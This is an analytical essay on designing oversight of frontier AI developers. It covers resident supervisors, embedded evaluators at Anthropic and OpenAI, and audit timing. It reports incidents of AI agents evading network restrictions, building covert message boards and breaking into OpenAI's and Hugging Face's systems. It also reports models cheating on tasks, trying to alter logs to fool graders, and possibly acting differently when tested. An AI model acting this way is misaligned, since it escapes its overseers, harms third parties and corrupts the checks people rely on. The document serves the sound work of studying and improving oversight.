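Many industries have inspectors, but Bennett finds the full combination of broad powers, constant monitoring and dedicated staff only in finance and nuclear power. He attributes this to five conditions. Companies in these industries can game predictable checks, their operations are hard for outsiders to understand, and things can go wrong quickly. Accidents are very damaging, and there are few enough companies for a regulator to watch each one closely.

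He warns that this explanation may be too simple, since the nuclear regime might owe more to public fear of accidents. The regime's history partly supports both views. The government tried out resident inspectors in 1974 and adopted them in 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. But there were only 20 inspectors in 1978, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* credits the accident with speeding up the expansion to every operating site by 1981.

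A developer that knows an auditor will rerun certain tests in March can prepare for them in February. Continuous supervision is harder to game, because the supervisor may ask for anything and keeps the year's plan secret. Bennett admits he doesn't know what makes some industries more prone to gaming than others, or whether AI is one of them, although the money involved suggests that it is. A further problem, which banking doesn't have, is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as METR's reviewers suspected of Claude Opus 4. Surprise visits to the company do little about this. Logs of the model's ordinary work are more useful, because they show how it behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test. A private auditor could also read these logs if a contract or a law allowed it.

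AI companies are complex, and people who follow one for years learn its systems, staff and habits. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why this would help and why it may not be enough. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to stay separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a United Nations scientific panel. An annual audit would have caught this only if it had fallen in the right weeks. But even engineers who were there every day saw a warning sign without recognising it, and a supervisor who knew the company less well might easily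 have done the same. This supports Bennett's view that constant light monitoring needs to be combined with occasional deep examinations.

Developers now do most of their safety testing around the release of a new model. Bennett thinks the worst dangers will come earlier, while a company uses its most advanced models for its own research. Such a model might sabotage its successor, copy itself out of the company's control, or be stolen, and an examiner could not use a release date to decide when to look. Events can move fast at this stage. After OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had misused and wiped the message board they had set up, the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

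It is less clear that supervisors could respond in time. Among the bank problems in New York that supervisors had closed by November 2014, ordinary "matters requiring attention" had stayed open for an average of 1.4 years, and those requiring *immediate* attention for a year. Many of these repairs meant rebuilding controls across a huge company, and supervisors want to see that a repair will last before they close the matter. A developer could switch off an AI agent much faster, but a supervisor would still need some way to impose temporary limits within days, because a letter and a repair plan would often come too late.

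**Stakes and cost.** Bennett assumes that an AI disaster could be at least roughly as bad as a banking collapse or a nuclear accident. Wills calls many of the most serious risks speculative, but he thinks this favours supervision, because officials can watch for a danger without banning anything. The expense also looks modest. With as many supervisors per company as New York had in 2014, five developers would need about a hundred. By comparison, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Finding the supervisors may be much harder than paying them. Governments can't match developers' salaries, so Wills hopes to attract experts with public service and the chance to make important decisions, though nobody has tested whether enough of them would come.

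A public regulator would have few companies to supervise. Bennett counts between three and six US companies at the frontier, compared with 54 American nuclear power plants and eight banking groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision. ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball would rather have private bodies certify developers, but accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that overseeing so few firms would not need a large increase in the government's capacity.

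This condition may not last, because matching what the best models could do a few years earlier tends to get cheaper. Bennett suggests lighter supervision for smaller companies if the number of companies grows. ARI expects that government examiners would eventually have more work than they could handle, and would then let accredited private firms take on compliance reviews while officials kept the adequacy reviews. Foreign developers are a separate problem, because a national supervisor has no right to enter offices in another country.

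### Judging safety without an agreed measure

The comparison with banks and reactors is weakest on measurement. Bank supervisors can use value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank might lose over a set period if markets turn against it. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core. The NRC also publishes performance indicators for each plant and colours them green, white, yellow or red according to how much they matter for safety. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, as Bennett acknowledges.

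He replies that this makes detailed rules a worse idea and flexible supervision a better one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give him some support in *From Principles to Rules*, where they suggest that, under several assumptions, regulators may be better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules in advance. An experienced examiner might well notice that a safety team is too small or that managers ignore it, long before anyone could write a rule about either.

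Banking supports only part of this reply. The Federal Reserve checks whether a bank has good ways of finding and managing its own risks, and an AI supervisor could already do the same for developers. But the Federal Reserve also makes its own assessment of the bank's financial strength, including how much capital it has to absorb losses, so a bank with excellent procedures and too little capital would fail. An AI supervisor has no equivalent number for how safe a model is, so it might pass a developer that has excellent procedures but a dangerous model.

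Testing the models themselves can fill some of the gap. ARI wants government teams to run these tests alongside the examiners who study each company's practices. The tests could show that a model had crossed a danger threshold and nobody had reacted, and the examiners could discover that the company had never run a test it promised. Both would still depend on somebody's judgement about where to set the threshold.

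Agreed measures also help a regulator decide when it can inspect less. The nuclear commission justified its cuts in 2026 with 25 years of results showing that some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. An AI supervisor would start without such a record, so if it found nothing in its first year, it would struggle to tell whether the company was safe or its own questions were poor. A developer, too, couldn't easily prove that it had met a standard that rests mainly on an examiner's judgement. ARI's answer is for the government to write minimum standards for safety frameworks and revise them regularly, using what the examiners learn. That seems a reasonable way to turn judgement into rules over time, but the early examiners, who know least, would shape the later rules.

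### Leaks, mission creep and selected evidence

A supervisor with access to every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Bennett would have supervisors do their most sensitive work at the company's offices, so that they never take home a copy of a model's weights. This protects the weights fairly well, but not the supervisor's own notes, which could include a list of security weaknesses that each developer has yet to fix. Working on site could also make supervisors less independent, which is partly why New York brought its bank teams back to its own offices. An AI agency might have to accept some loss of independence in exchange for better security, or rotate its staff more often.

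Politicians may keep adding duties, such as privacy or discrimination, until the supervisor has little time for catastrophic risks, a problem known as mission creep. Wills wants a clearly defined scope that covers only the most serious dangers. Bennett suggests making sure that other regulators deal with the other problems, but concedes that this is hard to do. ARI's blueprint shows that even a narrow plan can come under pressure to expand. It begins with five areas of risk, including harmful manipulation, which covers foreign influence campaigns. The regulator could add new areas but could not drop the original five, because they would be written into the law. But the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force lawmakers to look at the list again.

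The most serious of these objections is that supervisors mostly see what the company gives them. New York's bank supervision teams could demand any report, but they found the volume hard to get through, so they concentrated on what had changed. A team of twenty can't read everything that thousands of employees write, so it has to rely on summaries the company prepared. Banks ban their staff from discussing business over private email so that supervisors can check the messages later, but staff can still talk in person without leaving a record.

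Bennett replies that supervisor and company will deal with each other for years, so a company that hides something risks a much more intrusive investigation if the supervisor becomes suspicious. Bennett adds that any other regulator would have the same problem with less access. Both points are fair, but they deal with a company that conceals a problem it knows about, and sometimes the company doesn't know. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. An honest quarterly report written before that search would have left them out.

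Nuclear inspectors depend less on the plant's own account, because they can watch tests themselves and workers can complain to them directly. An AI regulator could get closest to this by searching the raw logs with its own tools and interviewing staff in private. It could then have looked for break-ins like these before Anthropic did, if someone at the agency had thought to.

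## The case for independent evaluators working inside the company

A public supervisor needs legal authority, which legislatures are slow to grant. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier developer permanently host a team of outside evaluators and give them much the same access as its own employees. Companies could start doing this at once. These embedded evaluators would monitor the company all year, as a supervisor does, but they would be private bodies working under contract, with no power to give orders. If they found something wrong and the company ignored them, they could tell the public.

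### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei made the proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It was the first of three steps for slowing AI development, and the only one a company could take alone, since the others were common standards among developers and agreements between governments. He said the step was urgent because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says.

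Amodei's argument starts from a weakness in what developers already publish. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). An evaluator who can look around inside the company depends much less on what the company chooses to disclose. Amodei also expects rival companies to agree on voluntary standards more easily if evaluators at each company can confirm that it is complying.

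In a second essay, he listed embedded evaluators among five minimum elements for American legislation and wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The blogger Zvi, who discusses the essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about that but doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless companies that fail them face consequences.

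Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). They would also have the right to publish without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", in a post quoted in Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*.

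### What evaluators could do before the pledges

METR had already worked with both companies in 2026. Its experience shows why an evaluator might want to work inside the company, and how much the developer controlled.

In June METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI let the testers query the model, including a version without its usual guardrails, and read its chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

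The model's open misbehavior partly reassured the testers, because OpenAI had caught it and told them. They would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that traditional pre-release tests cannot settle whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

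The best technical argument for embedding evaluators in the company is that they have to follow a model through training to find out whether its bad behaviour stopped or was only hidden. An embedded evaluator could check, for example, whether the developer had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

METR conducted the June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally agreed that this review would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had similar control earlier in the year, when each approved which of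 its non-public information METR could disclose.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a list of what outside investigators of such incidents would need. It included being able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI then invited in a team of three, whom METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names as Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk. Cotra and Wijk were METR staff, and Greenblatt was a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

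OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but the company set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The team's few days inside the company evidently still taught the public a good deal. Its 91-page report was the fullest account of the incident at the time, and it contained alarming new details about how the agents had coordinated, as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report, published at the same time, covered the whole two months in less depth.

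The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze the records because a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI's analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The team did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie.

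A longer stay would give people time to check more of the AI's summaries against the original logs. They would still need AI, because agents write far more than any team can read. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change as models improve.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They may not share customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

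METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a large improvement on the June terms at OpenAI, where only an informal understanding protected METR's conclusions.

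The improvement took some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to the Reuters story NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The exclusion of architecture shows why the two sides find it hard to agree on disclosure. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, Anthropic's rivals would want to know about it, and so would an evaluator whose methods depend on reading the model's written reasoning.

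METR is the only evaluator on these terms, which form the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could dispute in public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Readers of an "independent review" of Anthropic therefore need to know the evaluator's tier to tell whether the company had to approve its publication.

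Anthropic also set out four conditions that outside evaluators should meet. They need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the example of barring evaluators from holding the developer's shares or taking its funding. They also need sufficient access, including to how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish. Anthropic's lowest tier falls short of the last condition.

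METR's record suggests that it will use its freedom. In May, before it had employee-level access, METR published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which the reviewers thought was little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could take over the work completely. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later, which counts in the company's favour.

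Anthropic has continued to submit its reports to METR. METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to its *Updates*. It has also published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October. An outsider could hardly judge the acceleration from the company's products, because most of the evidence is in its researchers' daily work.

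### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said they also supported its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Each organisation has its own subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

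Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that tough testing does not bring it out, that models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo will see selected unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

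METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can choose what to search for within that run and judge whether OpenAI's own tests missed anything. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the agreements at length, METR had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour and also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses.

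Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they leave out. The two organizations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. This work may well be useful, but helping to fix a product is different from evaluating it independently.

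OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears an employee's account when there is no written record, which is when that account is most useful.

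| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | Permanent, under the September pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | One agreed subject for each assessor |
| Systems seen | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring records, according to the task; no internal Slack messages |
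| Who may be interviewed | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has approved; it can request others |
| Right to publish | No approval needed | Apollo: two reports with its own conclusions. Transluce: nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire: some findings |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; it can explain the effect |
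| Payment | Anthropic's conditions exclude evaluators that take its funding | OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. But the most important difference for verifying commitments is scope. Amodei's evaluators were supposed to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and METR can write about Anthropic's practices in general. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments has that purpose. The public may learn a lot from them about how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company tests them, but a developer could do well in all four and still have broken a promise about security or incident reports.

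### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has not given its assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages, where much of its daily conversation takes place. She compared this to being an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager would probably not want the company involved.

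Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October made similar objections. All three had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and they argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised such assessors continued, employee-like access.

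According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to talk freely to an outside assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step.

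These replies are reasonable for a pilot that OpenAI ran voluntarily. Developers also have reason to be cautious about outsiders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Altman promised employee-like access, and a brief assessment of selected material with approved interviewees falls far short of that. Zvi thinks even Anthropic has not delivered the full promise, because a company with nothing else to hide still has intellectual property to protect.

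### Six people and no power to compel

Anthropic compared its arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison describes the work fairly, since both kinds of examiner get to know one company well from the inside, but it is less convincing on team size. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that a team this small would spend most of its time keeping up with the reading and would leave some problems unexamined. The New York bank teams of 2014 were more than three times as large, counting their specialists.

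A team of six can still be useful if it chooses its subjects well. Anthropic picked the data reviewers saw in METR's 2025 review, but the embedded team can follow its own leads. Its members could trace one launch decision from start to finish, or ask several people the same question, as bank supervisors do. SecureBio and Faculty can take on other subjects. But a small team that reports no problem in its chosen area tells readers little about the rest of the company. METR has said its report will describe the limits of its access and scope. Krell would want the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

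The comparison with bank examiners fails because embedded evaluators have no comparable legal power. Banks cannot choose their examiners or send them away, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. An embedded evaluator can discover that a developer skipped a safety test, and can usually say so, but the developer can launch the model anyway.

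Publicity can influence a company even without the threat of a penalty. Anthropic faced none when it corrected parts of its 2025 sabotage report after METR asked questions, and a company that wants a reputation for safety will want to avoid a critical report from evaluators it invited in. Publicity works best when the company cares about its reputation and has made an honest mistake, and least when a launch is worth billions and the evaluator's warning is technical enough for the public to ignore.

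The company can also end the arrangement. Anthropic called METR's access permanent, but it made the commitment unilaterally, and a new chief executive or a bad year could lead it to reverse that decision. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, and METR could presumably disclose it. A company could avoid the embarrassment by reducing access gradually, such as by excluding a few more categories or answering requests more slowly. OpenAI would not have to expel Apollo, because Apollo's assessment ends after four months and OpenAI could decline to arrange another.

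## How quickly an audit finding goes out of date

Apollo's reports will describe OpenAI during four months of access, and a yearly audit describes a company during the weeks when the auditor was there, but customers and officials will rely on both for much longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The strength of this argument for continuous inspection depends mostly on whether a breach leaves a record and how much harm it does before anyone reads that record.

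### Configuration drift

Suppose an auditor reports in March that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. In April the developer connects the model to a web browser so it can look things up for customers. In May engineers loosen a filter that was blocking too many innocent questions about computer security, and in June a new version of the model goes on sale under the old name. The developer may not have broken any promise, and the report is still a true account of March. But because of this configuration drift, customers in June are using a product the auditor never tested. Findings can also go out of date when the developer changes nothing, because users find new uses for a system.

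Small changes to the set-up around a model can greatly change its behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems that are not part of its task. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software than with the bare set-up the company used for internal tests. An auditor who had examined only ChatGPT would have learned little about how the same model behaved inside the company. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board when they were allowed to reason more, so changing one setting could make an earlier finding misleading.

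A model that is still in training changes too. During one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch. A test early in that run would have made the model seem safer than it became.

Security findings can go out of date even faster. On 5 and 6 July 2026, after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal software service, OpenAI removed a shared password from new tasks and blocked the routes the agents had used. An auditor who visited on 7 July could have truthfully reported these repairs, but the next day agents reached the internet through the same service.

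Other findings last longer. If an audit establishes that the head of safety can block a launch and has the staff to evaluate launches, that will probably still be true in six months. Because findings go out of date at different rates, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which each one holds.

### Catching a breach while it is under way

Suppose a developer promises to monitor its internal AI agents, then stops, and doesn't start again until someone notices. An auditor checks every T days and always recognises the breach. If the breach is equally likely to start on any day, it lasts T/2 days on average before the auditor finds it, or about six months if audits are yearly.

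An inspector could instead arrive unannounced, on random days that average one visit every T days, so that the company can't plan around the visits. The average wait between a breach and the next visit is then T, or a whole year, even though the number of visits is the same. This is because random visits leave uneven gaps, and a breach is more likely to begin in a long gap than a short one, since the long gap contains more days.

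The benefit is clearest for a breach that ends by itself. Suppose the developer switches off its monitoring for 30 days to save computing power before a launch. If it chooses the dates without regard to the audit, a yearly auditor has a 30/365 chance of arriving during the breach, or about 8 per cent. With random visits averaging one a year, the chance of at least one visit in those 30 days is 1 − e^(−30/365), also about 8 per cent. But if the developer waits until the yearly auditor has left, no yearly audit will take place during the breach, while the chance of a random visit is still about 8 per cent.

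A supervisor who makes a cursory check every day can do better. If the supervisor has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the breach at each check, the chance of catching it within 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

| Method | Average wait to find a lasting breach | Chance of catching a 30-day breach that starts at random | Chance if the company plans around the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
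| Audit on the same date each year | 6 months | 8% | 0% |
| Unannounced visits, one a year on average | 12 months | 8% | 8% |
| Unannounced visits, one a month on average | 1 month | 63% | 63% |
| Daily checks that each notice it 2% of the time | 50 days | 45% | 45% |

In this example, thorough monthly visits catch more problems than superficial daily checks, so frequency is not all that matters. The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure, which is illustrative because nobody has measured how often an AI supervisor would notice a problem.

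The calculation also assumes that each day's check has an independent chance of catching the breach. If a supervisor misses the breach on Monday because the company's daily report has no line for it, Tuesday's report won't have one either, so a month of such checks may be little more likely to catch it than a single check. OpenAI's staff missed the importance of the message board in May and again in June, which suggests that repeated looks at the same evidence can fail for the same reason.

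### What the records show afterwards

These figures assume that the checker sees only what is happening on the day of the visit. Auditors also read records, which removes much of the advantage of being present when something happens.

If the developer switched off its monitoring for 30 days, about 8 per cent of the year's daily logs will show the gap. An auditor who picks 35 of those logs at random has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding the gap, however carefully the company timed it. If only 1 per cent of records show a breach, the auditor needs a sample of about 300, because the chance that all 300 look clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 is enough whether the company holds thirty thousand records or thirty million, but the sample must grow as breaches become rarer. If one record in 10,000 shows a breach, the auditor needs to read about 30,000.

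When a breach leaves accurate records, an auditor can usually find what an inspector would have found, so the two methods differ mainly in how soon they find it.

This depends on the auditor being able to draw from all the records, and a company may not know where they all are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found the first three Claude break-ins missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a break-in from January. The delay of about seven months was slightly longer than the average wait for a yearly audit.

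Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. If each break-in had occupied a single record, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have had to read more than half the records. Sampling is therefore impractical for events this rare, and the auditor has to search every record by machine and find a way to check the results.

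Before relying on logs, an auditor should also check that the systems under examination can't edit them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to keep the automated grader from detecting that they had cheated, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read.

Some breaches, such as a spoken agreement to hold back an incident report, leave no record. A supervisor who talks to staff every week is more likely to hear about them than an auditor who asks ten months later, when people have forgotten or left.

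### How much delay is acceptable

Finding a breach late is tolerable if someone can still fix it. A developer that skipped a safety test in June can run it in December, and if the model passes, the delay may have done no harm. But if someone stole the model's weights in June, discovering the theft in December can't get them back, however good the audit is.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, decides how much delay it can accept by estimating conversion time. This is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for their compounds. It gives one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months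 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's timeliness goals apply this principle by allowing one month for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor and for plutonium already separated from used fuel, three months for either material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The goals are longer for countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

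Even in nuclear inspection, the one-month goal only loosely matches the time a country would need to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, which could be as little as ten days. The estimates leave out transport and assembly time, and assume that the country has already built the facilities and tested the process. Inspectors also have to watch for borrowing, in which a country brings in material from another site to fill the gap during an inspection. A developer could similarly move engineers onto a neglected safety team for the fortnight of an audit. Unannounced visits make such borrowing much harder.

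The IAEA now designs its inspections country by country, based on each country's technical abilities and record of cooperation. But the principle of checking most often where harm could follow fastest applies well to AI. A yearly audit is probably enough for a developer's management structure, because the company can still fix any faults in it. Catching an undeclared three-month training run before the model is finished requires checks at least every few weeks. No interval is short enough to prevent the theft of model weights, so a verifier has to examine the defences beforehand.

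Attacks by AI agents on other computers are closer in speed to the theft of model weights than to the making of bomb parts. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A daily inspection could have missed the whole sequence. The time it takes to make bomb parts changes little from year to year, but AI agents are getting faster and more capable, so an inspection timetable that was adequate in 2026 might be too slow a year later.

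### Three incidents from 2026

Hugging Face caught and contained the break-in to its systems, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI was investigating a security alert from the day before when it realised that its own models were behind the attack.

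OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 5 July another alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took that service offline, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days later.

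Hugging Face's disclosure came 69 days after the first known misbehaviour on 8 May. A yearly audit on a random date had about a one in five chance of falling within that period, and the auditor would still have had to recognise the problem. An earlier audit might have helped by finding long-standing weaknesses. For instance, many tasks shared one password, and the leaders in charge of detecting incidents never learned why the agents' messages mattered.

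A live supervisor had a better chance of stopping the attack, though probably not on 27 June, when it would have been natural to accept the on-call engineers' judgement. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger. A supervisor who heard about it could have asked OpenAI to keep the tests off until it understood how the agents had got so far, which would probably have prevented the attack. Someone at OpenAI would have had to pass on the alert within two days, and the supervisor would have needed the power to insist. METR's investigators came after the attack, so they could only explain it.

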